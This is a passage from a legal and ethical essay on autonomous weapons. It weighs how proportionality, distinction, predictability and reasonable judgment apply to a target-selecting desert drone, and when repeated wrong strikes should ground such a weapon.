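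Sari's argument also leaves out the attacker's other options. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on those options. If an army also has a drone with a working video link, an operator could check the vehicle before the strike. A commander who sends the autonomous drone instead gives up that check. This objection does not apply where jamming makes the link useless.

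The timing matters most for proportionality. Suppose a drone is to search an area containing ten tanks, nine in open country and one beside a café, where a strike would kill ten civilians. The mission would kill an average of one civilian per tank, which a commander might accept, but the strike beside the café could well be excessive on its own. Neither approach allows the commander to rely on the average. On the ICRC's approach, the commander must exclude the café's surroundings before launch or not launch at all. On Sari's approach, the judgment comes when the drone finds the tank, so either an operator must make it, or the drone must make it or recognize the problem and hold fire. If the drone can't do that reliably and has no link to an operator, Sari's approach also requires the commander to exclude the café's surroundings or not launch.

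Sari would let designers hand a task to the system only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and can account afterward for how it did. The desert drone meets the first condition while it stays in the desert, but it probably fails the second, because after a wrong strike the operator could report the score but not the reason for it. Sari based this threshold on the June draft's requirement that functions be predictable and explainable, which the states deleted ten days after his article appeared.

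### Reasonable judgment and repeated assessment

Trumbull's view that lawful use requires a reasonable judgment, not certainty, would more readily permit the desert drone. A commander who has the trial results, has surveyed the area and knows that few civilians drive there could reasonably launch it. The standard is also realistic, since no one demands certainty of artillery crews. Its weakness is that it gives no number, so commanders may disagree about whether a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is reasonable. If no one can explain how a weapon makes its decisions, a commander also has less basis for judging how it will behave in places unlike those in the trials.

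For an ordinary attack, courts ask what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the object that was hit. Sari cites the appeals judgment in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader. When an autonomous drone selects the target, no person has a belief about that object. A court would instead have to ask what the commander could reasonably have believed about the drone, so the main evidence would be its test records and the choice of where to use it.

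The philosopher Nathan Wood has defended autonomous weapons against the charge that they violate distinction. One possible defense is that distinction binds people, not their equipment. A shell can't tell a soldier from a civilian, yet a gunner can use it lawfully by aiming at a military objective. Soldiers also can't fully explain how they recognize a tank. On this reasoning, the desert drone doesn't have to understand what a civilian is, and nobody has to understand its network, as long as its user can expect it to strike tanks.

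That is a good answer to the claim that such weapons are unlawful by nature, but it doesn't show that a particular launch is lawful. The gunner chose a place to aim at, whereas the drone's user chose only a category and an area, so the defense depends on how often the drone is right in that area. In the earlier example, a district with 2,060 vehicles where 60 percent of strikes were wrong, the user could not claim to be directing the weapon at tanks. Another difference is that a soldier who recognizes tanks by instinct can answer questions about a mistake and be told not to repeat it.

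Another proposal is to repeat the assessment whenever a weapon fails, instead of relying on the one made before its first use. Existing law gives some support for this, because attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. A commander who learns that a drone has hit a bus can no longer rely on the original trials alone.

It is hard to decide how many wrong strikes should ground the drone. If its error rate is 1 percent, there is still an 18 percent chance of at least one wrong strike in the first 20. A rule that grounded the drone for good after a single mistake would often remove a weapon that was performing as promised. Three wrong strikes in 20 would be much stronger evidence that the error rate was higher, since a drone with a 1 percent rate would do that only about once in 1,000 sets of 20 strikes. But waiting for the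 third would mean accepting two more strikes on civilian vehicles after the first warning. Suspending the drone temporarily after each mistake avoids having to choose between these two rules, provided investigators can work quickly.

Investigators can work faster if someone can explain how the weapon selects targets, though their speed also depends on other things. If they found that Patriot had fired because its limit on speed was too low, they could change the limit and check the new rule on paper. With the desert drone, they would know only that the network had given one bus a high score. Until experiments showed which features had produced that score, they could not tell whether the fault affected one model of bus or every large vehicle with a flat roof. Meanwhile, the commander would have to keep the drone away from all such vehicles.
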